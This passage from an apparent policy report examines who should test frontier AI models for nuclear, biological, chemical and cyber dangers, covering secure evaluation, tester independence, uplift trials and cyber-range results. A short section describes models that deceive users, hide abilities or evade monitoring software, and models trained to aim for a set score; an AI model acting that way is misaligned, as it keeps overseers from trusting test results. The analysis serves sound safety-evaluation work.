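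**The government can pass on a sanitised result.** It runs the test and removes the secrets before telling the developer anything. The result could be a pass or fail, a score, a general warning or, as with NNSA, a list of indicators. Developers can act on it immediately without clearances, and several can use the same list. For most companies, this is probably the cheapest way to benefit from secret knowledge.

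Sanitising a finding can remove the reasons for it along with the secrets. A developer who is told only that a model "raises concern" does not know whether to change its training, block a subject or delay its release. A classifier built from NNSA's list may also miss dangers that were too sensitive to include. Reviewing every disclosure for secrets takes time, and a cautious reviewer will remove too much.

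Even a very short answer can reveal secret information. If a secret number lies between 1 and 1,024, each answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the range, so ten answers are enough to find the number. A tester who reports a pass or a fail on questions a company has chosen can reveal secrets in a similar way. NNSA can limit the leak by choosing the questions itself, reporting one result for a large set, or refusing repeated requests, but each precaution also makes the result less useful for finding and fixing a fault.

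In principle, a government could test a model on secret questions without the developer seeing the questions or the government seeing the model's weights. On 27 March 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this kind of work. They will study how to test AI systems when the data, the model or the test questions must stay confidential for commercial, privacy or national-security reasons.

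OpenMined's main program, PySyft, lets researchers analyse private data without seeing it or getting a copy, as Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* explains. Typically, the owner keeps the data on its own computer and gives the researcher an invented sample in the same format. The researcher writes analysis code that works on the sample. The owner checks the code, runs it on the real data and releases only the approved result, such as an average score.

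Testing a model is harder, because the government wants to keep its questions secret and the developer its model. One option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that can run a program without letting the machine's owner look inside. The questions and the model would go in encrypted, and only the score would come out. The government and the developer would both have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Another option is to calculate directly on encrypted numbers, which requires less trust in the hardware but is so slow that testing a leading model at length would be impractical.

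The weapons laboratories have used a related idea for training. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore each hold data that they cannot easily share, even with one another. In a pilot project that Homeland Security News Wire describes, each laboratory trained a copy of a model on its own data and sent only the updated weights to the others. The software averaged the three sets of weights, sent the average back and repeated the process, which produced one shared model without any exchange of files.

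A private developer could not easily repeat this success. All three laboratories belong to NNSA's complex, and they signed a memorandum to govern the exchange, a sensible precaution because model weights can retain traces of their training data. A commercial company is outside that complex, and Restricted Data remains restricted when it is encrypted. The government would have to approve the enclave or the encrypted calculation for nuclear secrets before NNSA could put a real question into it. NIST's announcement does not mention nuclear weapons, and its example is measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity.

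Concealment also makes elicitation harder. The government testers of o1 could work around its formatting errors because they could read its attempts. Testers who receive only a score cannot tell whether a model was unable to answer a question about enriching uranium or put the right answer in the wrong box. Letting a cleared person read a sample of the conversations would solve this, but it would bring back the need for a clearance, a secure room and an approved computer.

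## 2024 and 2025: the argument over who should test what

Secrecy law left developers with few possible partners for testing AI models for nuclear dangers, but they had more choice for biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. In 2024 and 2025, policy researchers tried to find general rules for dividing this testing between governments, independent specialists and developers.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined what AI policy could learn from other dangerous industries. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) covered who should write the tests. The papers agree on a lot, partly because Merlin Stein and Robert Trager, both at Oxford, worked on each of them. Trager also helped write two of the later replies.

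### Lessons from other industries

Stein and colleagues studied nine inspection systems, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. The systems covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings and large online platforms, as well as cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, electricity grids and defence contractors. The researchers divided each inspection into three steps, which were developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. These steps correspond closely to setting, running and judging an AI test.

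Public bodies did more of this work where "criticality" was high. Stein and colleagues use the word for a combination of how much harm outsiders could suffer, how uncertain the risk is, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies also did more in industries with few firms, which need fewer inspections.

From this pattern they derived three steps:

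1. Decide how critical the test is. If it is critical, the tester should be a public body or a private specialist whom a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of tests that involve no sensitive information favours private firms.
3. Choose the kind of tester that fits: a public body, a specialist it appoints, a firm the developer chooses, or the developer's own staff.

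For AI, Stein and colleagues recommended that public bodies take a direct part in tests that concern national security or similarly grave risks, need more than ordinary access to the model, and involve sensitive information. Private firms under public oversight could run standard benchmarks and check how developers manage risk and protect their systems. Stein and colleagues did not cover what happens after a test, including who should be able to stop a release.

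The comparisons fit AI unevenly.

| Industry | Who inspects | What carries over to AI | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | A public agency takes part at every stage and oversees those to whom it delegates checks | Complex technology that can kill outsiders | Aircraft designs change slowly, and the agency can keep a plane on the ground |
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | Public inspectors and plant staff collect evidence, and the agency judges it | Sensitive details, and mock attacks that resemble safeguard tests | Inspectors ask whether a plant is protected, not what it could teach a weapon maker |
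| Medical software | The regulator takes part at every stage, with outside help in collecting evidence | Trials with people | Medical trials can study the real illness, while weapons trials need substitute tasks |
| Company accounts | Private auditors, under public oversight | Checking whether a developer followed its own policy | Accountants apply settled rules, while AI testers look for unknown abilities |
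| Electricity-grid cybersecurity | Outside firms do much of the work, and the public body mainly sets standards | Skilled attackers and sensitive information | A grid's defences are easier to list than a model's abilities |

Of these comparisons, the one with company accounts fits dangerous-capability tests least well. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) pointed out that nobody had yet set quality standards for tests of general-purpose models, although the EU's AI law already required such tests for models that pose systemic risks.

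The electricity grid fits the theory poorly. Stein and colleagues rated both the possible harm and the sensitivity of the information as high, yet outside firms do much of the inspecting. Criticality therefore explains only part of who inspects what, and they acknowledge that history and politics also play a role.

Stein and colleagues' measurements are also rough. They estimated how uncertain a risk was partly from the length of the relevant international standards, and how rare a skill was from salaries. On their scale from 1 to 3, which averages all the conditions they measured, company accounts score 1.43 and nuclear plant cybersecurity 2.66. AI scores from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on assumptions about the industry and its dangers. The cases therefore support direct government testing mainly for readers who already think the risks are severe. Stein and colleagues also recorded who inspects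 in each case but did not measure whether the inspections work.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds the examples of banking and meat production, where inspectors work on the company's premises. This is a better model for dangers that arise inside a developer's own systems. But AI testers, unlike meat inspectors, often don't know what to look for.

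### Who should write the tests

Thurnherr and colleagues focused on writing tests, which includes choosing the threat scenario, the questions and the scoring rules. They considered four arrangements: a government body could write a test alone, a government body could write one with contractors, outside groups could write one with grants from governments, foundations or companies, or a developer could write its own.

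They listed eight criteria for choosing between these arrangements, although their abstract counts nine. Four concern the risk:

- the specialist knowledge that the test requires
- the sensitivity of the information and the need for clearances
- the urgency of the test
- how far the writers' incentives favour preventing the harm

The other four concern the method:

- the access to the model that the writers need
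- the cost
- the technical skill
- how easily others can verify that the test works

A government would first use the criteria to identify who can write a given test, then choose among those candidates by speed and independence. If the best candidate had a conflict of interest, the government would also ask whether a public body could detect a faulty test, and how quickly.

Thurnherr and colleagues worked through three examples, and their recommendations differed even within biology. They recommended that government bodies themselves write a test that uses deep access to a model to check whether it can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. For a trial of whether a model helps people by explaining unclassified biology, they preferred funding several outside groups and perhaps requiring developers to write tests that others can verify. They preferred the same approach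 for cyberattack tests that need only prompts and answers.

Thurnherr and colleagues do not weight their criteria, and two of them can conflict. If harm could come soon and no good test exists, they favor whoever can write one fastest. If preventing the harm is especially important and private testers have other incentives, they want a publicly accountable body to play a bigger part. A serious danger can easily meet both conditions, and the developer is often the one who can write a test fastest.

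Dividing the work may also lead people to misread a result if they do not know how somebody else built the test. The UK AI Safety Institute was more cautious about general rules. In a post on designing and running third-party tests, it called testing a new and rapidly changing science and said it was not offering "robust recommendations".

### The case for government leadership

Governments have information that others may not legally see. Their intelligence about attackers helps testers choose a realistic threat scenario, even when the test questions are unclassified. Some developers accept this argument. When Microsoft agreed to government testing in May 2026, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote that companies could not run national-security tests on their own, according to the news site Cybersecurity Dive.

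Some of this knowledge could reach developers, though. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls on federal agencies to sponsor security clearances for people at AI companies and to share threat intelligence with them. The main purpose is to protect the companies from spies and disloyal staff, but it could also help cleared employees write better tests.

A legislature can also give a public body powers that private testers lack, such as the right to examine a model before release or to keep it off the market. The British and American institutes had neither power in 2024, so this argument supports a new law as much as it supports a public tester.

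The people an attack would harm never agreed to a developer's terms, and the developer would not bear the full cost of their injuries. Stein and colleagues treat this as a standard reason for governments to intervene. Voters can hold a government accountable for poor testing, but only if they learn about it.

Governments may also need tests for diplomacy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that testing each other's models could help countries trust that they were all keeping a promise to slow AI development. Only governments could make such a promise, but each would have little reason to trust tests run by a rival's intelligence service.

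### Doubts about government testers

The most practical doubt is whether there would be enough inspectors. Stein and colleagues calculated how many inspectors other industries had per billion dollars of revenue and applied those ratios to a US AI industry that they valued at $25 billion. This gave 100–200 staff at the rate for medical devices, 600–900 at the rate for aircraft and 1,250–2,000 at the rate for nuclear plant cybersecurity. That range is too wide for planning, and revenue is a poor guide to staffing because a developer can double its sales without releasing more models.

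They also collected estimates from 11 people in AI companies, public bodies, universities and non-profit groups. Expert red-teaming of one model for CBRN dangers might occupy 10 to 100 people for a month if the risks proved serious, whereas standard benchmarks would occupy one to three people for a week. One such red-teaming exercise could have occupied all of the UK institute's research staff in early 2024. Hiring more testers is difficult because, as Kennedy and colleagues note, AI developers employ most of the people who can do expert testing on a large scale.

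Stein and colleagues note that political interference, corruption and the hope of a later job in industry can also weaken a public tester. Politics can keep results from the public, as with NIST's unpublished red-teaming report, or disrupt cooperation, as with the 2026 ban on Anthropic's products in federal agencies. CAISI later halted its public reports.

Secrecy makes such problems harder to see. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote on LinkedIn in 2026 that a capability test is only as good as its threat model, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He wanted CAISI to publish what it was testing for as well as which companies it was working with. It could do that for most scenarios without releasing the test questions.

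Neither Stein and colleagues nor Thurnherr and colleagues discuss a government tester that also wants to use the model. A defence ministry might be lenient with a supplier it depends on, or use a bad result as leverage in a contract dispute. An intelligence service has a further conflict when a model proves good at finding unknown flaws in software. The service could warn the software's owners, or keep the flaws secret and exploit them. The US government already makes that choice case by case for flaws its own staff find.

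An intelligence service may be the best judge of an attack because it carries out attacks. A government could reduce conflicts of interest by separating its testers from the staff who buy models or carry out attacks, and by requiring the testers to report dangerous findings to the developer. But the separation would cut the testers off from some of the people who know most about attacks.

### Independent evaluators

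*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes third-party evaluators from developers and their contractors. It says third parties offer scale, diversity and independence, and that thousands of people are willing to test models. But scale and diversity matter little for most weapons tests, because those tests need specialists.

A better argument for independent testers is their skill, since many leading virologists and network-security experts work outside both government and AI companies. Several independent groups can also repeat one another's tests and publish their disagreements, unless the material is too dangerous to share. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that funding a range of groups would protect the system if a government institute lost its budget.

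Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) made a fuller case for private auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They wanted to stop relying on companies "grading their own homework" without depending entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Their auditors would examine a company's practices as well as its models. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. Those organisations could gain from the proposal, which is a reason to look closely at how it would keep auditors independent.

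Independent evaluators can easily become dependent on the companies they test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that testing takes time and money and requires data, logs and model access that the developers mostly hold. Developers have also left themselves room to refuse outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy, which promises it "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which promises it "when available and feasible". Stein and colleagues cite research from other fields on auditors who hope for repeat business, including an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

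*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that authority to design a test is of little use without control of the computers, money and model access needed to run it. The paper examines twelve evaluation projects concerned with African languages, institutions or users, and three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. In one exercise, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and impersonation, but Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran a model itself. Evaluators who designed their tests but did not control the resources needed to run them had at most partial independence. The sample is small and mostly far removed from weapons testing, but a biosecurity group could be in the same position if a developer withdrew access to its model.

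Brundage and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Auditors would disclose their financial ties.
- Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor.
- People would have to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies.
- A non-profit body, working to standards approved by the government, would audit the auditors, much as one already does for US accountants.

Thurnherr and colleagues would also let a public body negotiate access to models on the evaluators' behalf. Several of these remedies need government help, so evaluators would probably have to rely on public support to become more independent of developers.

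### Developers

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) gives developers the primary responsibility for testing because they know and control what they build. Developers still had the advantages they had in 2023, including speed and the ability to fix faults immediately. Thurnherr and colleagues add that company testing can cost little for the expertise it provides.

Thurnherr and colleagues see a case for making AI companies pay for most of the testing, since they gain most from the models. They consider it riskier to let the companies design the tests or interpret the results, especially when governments will use those results to regulate them.

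Kennedy and colleagues summarise two criticisms of in-house red-teaming: testers often know too much about the system to judge it without bias, and they favour the company's own categories of harm. Companies may also keep what they learn to themselves, which Stein and colleagues compare with oil companies' research on climate change.

Governments could try to change these incentives instead of moving the tests elsewhere. CSET suggests that legal liability for harm might make developers test more thoroughly, but notes that harm from AI is hard to quantify and that liability would not necessarily make a company more open. Weapons pose a further problem, because no payment could make up for a catastrophe.

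### Applying the criteria to four tests

The table applies the criteria of Stein and colleagues and of Thurnherr and colleagues to four tests. The resulting assignments are not findings from either paper, and people who weigh the criteria differently could reach other answers.

| Test | Who sets it | Who runs it | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapon knowledge | Government weapons specialists | The same specialists, with cleared engineers from the developer | Government, with a check by a second cleared laboratory |
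| Virology troubleshooting | Independent virologists, with government advice on likely attackers | Several independent groups | Independent virologists judge the answers, and government judges what they would be worth to an attacker |
| Attacks on computer networks | Independent experts for ordinary attacks, government for attacks at the level of a state | Independent groups and government, with frequent repeats by the developer | Independent experts confirm whether an attack worked, and government judges the possible damage |
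| A model acting against its operators' wishes | Independent evaluators, with help from the developer | Independent evaluators working inside the company | Independent evaluators, who report grave unresolved problems to government |

Secrecy law largely determines who can test models for nuclear-weapon knowledge, as it did in NNSA's work with Claude. This conflicts with the criterion of verification, because outsiders cannot check the results. A second opinion could come from another cleared laboratory or from a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a non-profit laboratory that works mainly for a sponsoring agency, but neither would be fully independent of the government.

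**Virology troubleshooting.** In this test, the model must explain why a laboratory procedure failed and how to correct it. Thurnherr and colleagues give troubleshooting as an example of something people without clearances can test, and working virologists hold most of the necessary tacit knowledge. But by Stein and colleagues' criteria, the severity and uncertainty of the harm are reasons for a public body to take part. The division in the table is a compromise in which government supplies what it knows about attackers and virologists handle the laboratory science.

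Cost and access complicate this division. Thurnherr and colleagues expect a study of how much a model helps people with unclassified biology to be fairly cheap to develop and to need little special access to the model. This may be true of designing the study, but running it in a laboratory costs much more and requires a version of the model with reduced safeguards. A small group of virologists could therefore be the best choice to design the test but lack the money or model access to run it.

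**Attacks on computer networks.** Several independent groups could do much of this testing, because testers can easily confirm a successful attack on a practice network. But CSET warns that a model's usefulness to an attacker also depends on the target network, which a test of the model alone does not cover. Governments know more about the weaknesses of military systems and essential services.

The need for speed conflicts most sharply with the need for independence in cyber testing. A developer can repeat a cyber test every time it changes a model, much faster than any outsider could. But the developer also has the most to lose from a bad result, and the government agency that knows the most about attacks may want to use the model in its own. The comparison with the electricity grid suggests a partial answer, since private firms already inspect sensitive systems under public standards.

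A model that acts against its operators' wishes might deceive its users, hide an ability or evade the software that monitors it. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research showing that people can prompt or train models to hide specific abilities or aim for a specific score. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety, and testers may need to study how the model works internally. For these tests, access to the model matters much more than access to state secrets.

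Charnock and colleagues argue that outside testers should have access similar to an employee's, because part of the danger depends on how the developer monitors and restricts the AI agents on its own systems. In a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the company's monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Under Stein and colleagues' criteria, a test that needs deep access and concerns serious harm could be a public body's responsibility. Developers and a few independent groups have the advantage in speed and skill. Placing independent evaluators inside the company is a reasonable compromise, but they may become less independent of the people they work beside. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators editorial control of their public reports and let the developer remove only sensitive information. The developer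 could still end the evaluators' access after an unfavourable report, unless a law or binding contract guaranteed it.

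## 2025 and 2026: what specialist knowledge adds to a test

The researchers who tried to work out who should test AI models in 2024 and 2025 repeatedly argued that those who know most about a danger should have a large part in testing for it. But a good test needs at least four kinds of expertise, and few people have more than one. Tests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from 2025 and 2026 show what each kind contributes. In several of these tests, specialists also badly misjudged what novices or models could do.

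### Four kinds of expertise

| Expertise | What testers use it for | Who has most of it |
|---|---|---|
| The science and its tacit knowledge | Writing realistic tasks and recognising a dangerous answer | Working scientists and security engineers, in and out of government |
| Intelligence about real adversaries | Choosing a plausible attacker and judging what the model's help would be worth to them | Intelligence, defence and police agencies |
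| Elicitation | Getting the model to show its full ability | Developers and a few testing organisations |
| Experimental design | Choosing comparison groups, sample sizes and statistics | People who run trials in medicine and the social sciences |

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, advises testers to establish, among other things, which bottleneck a model removes or weakens. A virologist can often identify the bottleneck without knowing which hostile groups are stuck at it. An intelligence officer may know which groups are stuck but be unable to get a useful answer out of the model. Either could draw the wrong conclusion from a trial with too few people.

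All these specialists are in short supply. In a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025), a member of the institute's staff, suggested that few realistic practice networks exist partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real ones. He thought that was probably a good thing. In chemistry and biology, one firm supplied experts to both main studies of January 2024. Other contractors now offer similar help, such as Signature Science, whose *National Security* page advertises researchers and threat specialists to AI developers. Experience of trials is also limited. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found that earlier hands-on laboratory studies of AI help were rare, and that they had ten participants or fewer, were short, or both.

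### Written tests in virology

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, relies mainly on scientific knowledge. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and why an experiment has gone wrong. It includes knowledge that could be used to cause harm but leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results, the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Human experts answered 21.1% of the text-only questions correctly.

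The experts may have scored so low because virologists specialise narrowly, and someone skilled with one virus may never have handled another. Ambiguous questions or strict marking could also have lowered their scores. A model that scored 40% would nearly double the experts' average, but it would still give a novice more wrong answers than right ones.

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers similar laboratory skills, also uses some knowledge of attackers. Biosecurity experts selected its pathogens for their potential use in weapons. Once virologists have such a list, they can write the questions without any knowledge of terrorism.

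Specialists also have to keep replacing old questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many tasks no longer revealed much about new models. It used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)), where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty.

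Suppose two models have abilities of 4 and 5. They have a 98% and 99% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly, so that question barely separates them. On a question of difficulty 4.5, their chances are 38% and 62%. Ellison and colleagues found that some hard tasks still separated the models they studied, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that in theory matter for real-world risks. An old, easy benchmark would not have shown those gains.

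### Trials with people

In Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. The groups were too small for the trial to measure uplift precisely. Like RAND's January 2024 exercise, the trial was also limited because participants did not carry out their plans.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible harmful uses.

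The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices did not get all the help the models could give. They may have asked poor questions or overruled correct answers. A trial that recruits only inexperienced users can miss what an experienced user would achieve.

Hong and colleagues ran the comparison in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Between June and August 2025, 153 people spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They practised measuring liquids, kept human cells alive, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured RNA. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

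The organisers gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. Participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups so that the assessors could not tell who had used a model.

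Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Partial results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

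The researchers then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It estimated that success at a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with a model, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect, although the analysis gave a probability of about 86% that models helped. For completing the whole sequence of three central tasks, it estimated a ratio of only 1.32, much lower than the near tripling that multiplying 1.4 across the three tasks would suggest.

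The trial tested models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available only on day 28. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, and Hong and colleagues warned against using their figures as a worst-case estimate even for the models of early 2026.

Experts had expected many more people to succeed. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8% would complete the central tasks without a model and 40.4% with one. In a separate survey, subject specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Neither pilot tests nor expert advice had shown how hard the work would be for novices.

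The specialists had also misjudged which tasks were hard. They expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet, while DNA assembly and virus production stopped far more people than expected. Such misjudgments matter because threat assessments often rely on an expert's opinion about which step would stop an attacker.

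### Why written and laboratory results differ

The intervals for the computer and laboratory studies' estimates narrowly miss overlapping, since one starts at 2.63 and the other ends at 2.62. However, the studies measure different things, because a correct answer completes a computer-based test but is only the first step in laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues suggest that written benchmarks make models look better than they are because experts write the questions. Experts use the right technical terms and include the details that matter, while a novice may not know what to ask, which follow-up question would help or when an answer is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with access to models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right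 ones.

Some skills are also hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them. Participants with models could have shown them photographs of their work, but 40% never uploaded an image. As the weeks passed, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without models increasingly believed that one would have helped.

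Poor elicitation may explain part of the result. All participants had four hours of training in using LLMs before the trial, and better-trained users might have done better. But those who used the models most were not clearly more successful at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check this.

The British government has described the evidence more confidently. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before, but it gave no figure for this help. The claim could be consistent with the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which participants did somewhat better at cell culture with models, but that trial gives little support for a large effect on a whole project.

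Written tests and laboratory trials cannot replace each other. Developers can give a new model a written test in hours, whereas Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in a laboratory and published their results six months later. Testers could sensibly use the slow trials to find out which quick tests predict real performance, and then stop relying on the others.

Even the laboratory trial left out parts of an attack that depend on who is attempting it. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or buy materials without arousing suspicion, and they practised the steps separately instead of completing one continuous project. Hong and colleagues consulted an advisory board that included national-security experts, virologists and biosecurity specialists on the design and on whether publication was safe. The industry's Frontier Model Forum, one of two funders, had a representative on the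 board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

### A chemistry test built with a government partner

Chemistry has had no public trial of this size. The main recent contribution is DualChem, a benchmark from Scale AI, a company that builds tests and evaluation systems, and the US testing centre CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale released it on 28 October under a research agreement announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked which national-security subject should come first. Scale contributed experience in building tests, and the government contributed knowledge of a range of risks and the ability to bring people together.

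Experts assembled DualChem's 600 questions on subjects including molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are ambiguous because the same process could make a useful substance or a dangerous one, whereas earlier benchmarks had mostly used openly harmful requests. Scale kept the data private so that developers could not train their models on it.

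Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. FedScoop reports no comparison with novices working without a model, so these figures do not measure uplift.

The results on refusals are more useful. The models' risk ratings differed considerably from the experts', and the models usually answered a question even when they flagged a possible harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

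Chemists ask many flagged questions for good reasons, and a model that refused them all would be of little use to them. Worryingly, though, the decision to answer did not depend on the balance between risk and benefit. A developer could train a model to recognise more of the dangerous questions without making it safer, because recognition did not lead to refusal. Someone who knows chemistry has to provide the ratings that reveal this problem, because a refusal rate alone would not.

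Scale has a commercial interest in these findings because worrying results help it sell more tests. It built the test, ran the models on it and presented the results, and Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that it could easily build more tests in any field the government cared about. Keeping the questions private is good practice, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether they are realistic. CAISI could reduce this problem by having chemists with no ties to Scale mark a sample of the answers.

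### Building a network for models to attack

Each of UK AISI's early hacking tests ended when the model found a hidden string of characters. Ghanem gave several reasons for the institute's later move to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The older challenges mostly used Linux servers, and every machine could usually reach every other one. They had few false trails and seldom included monitoring that an attacker had to evade. Solutions to public challenges were also available online.

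A realistic range needs several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network and clues in one part that help an attacker elsewhere. Software can generate networks, but Ghanem said it struggles to link the parts of a network into a coherent story. The institute ran many virtual machines on powerful physical servers because the simpler software it had used before could not easily support Windows or realistic monitoring. Ghanem had also found commercial ranges unsuitable because most were for training people.

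The institute turned to SpecterOps, a US security firm, for its own ranges. The company's sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, quotes UK AISI thanking SpecterOps for its expertise in designing and building them. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, became the institute's best-known test. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes it as deliberately vulnerable and spread over four subnets, or separate sections of a network. The attacker starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database.

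*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, which include exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs operate. Recording each milestone shows how far a model got before it failed, which a pass-or-fail result would not show.

Long chains also make small improvements look large. If a model had the same chance of success at every step and could not retry, it would need a success rate of about 96.3% per step to complete all 32 steps in 30% of its attempts. Raising that rate to 98.4% would double completions to 60%. This is only an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry some. But it shows why testers should look at partial progress as well as complete attacks.

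UK AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours. For a separate collection of shorter tasks, it timed experts on over a third and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It had only a few human timings for the six longest of these tasks, and a different expert could have been much faster or slower.

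The time a task takes a person is also a rough guide to how difficult it will be for a model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security firm Irregular, gives an example from tests of the OpenAI model released in September 2026. The firm divides tasks on real software and hardware into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy tasks, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, so its success rate did not fall across these three levels as the experts' difficulty labels rose. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, and neither model solved an Elite task.

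Elicitation can change the scores as much as the choice of tasks. UK AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each shorter task to compare results over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. On the ranges, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected a higher limit to raise the scores further.

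Human testers still do work that automatic scoring can't. Ghanem described how specialists experiment freely with each new model, because its abilities may have improved in areas the existing tests don't cover.

### Results from April to December 2026

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 |
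| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| July | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

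Claude Mythos Preview, whose abilities later prompted changes in US testing policy, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that tests attacks on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The test therefore showed little about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

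Weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones twice in ten attempts. Differences this small mean little, because three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence that it had improved.

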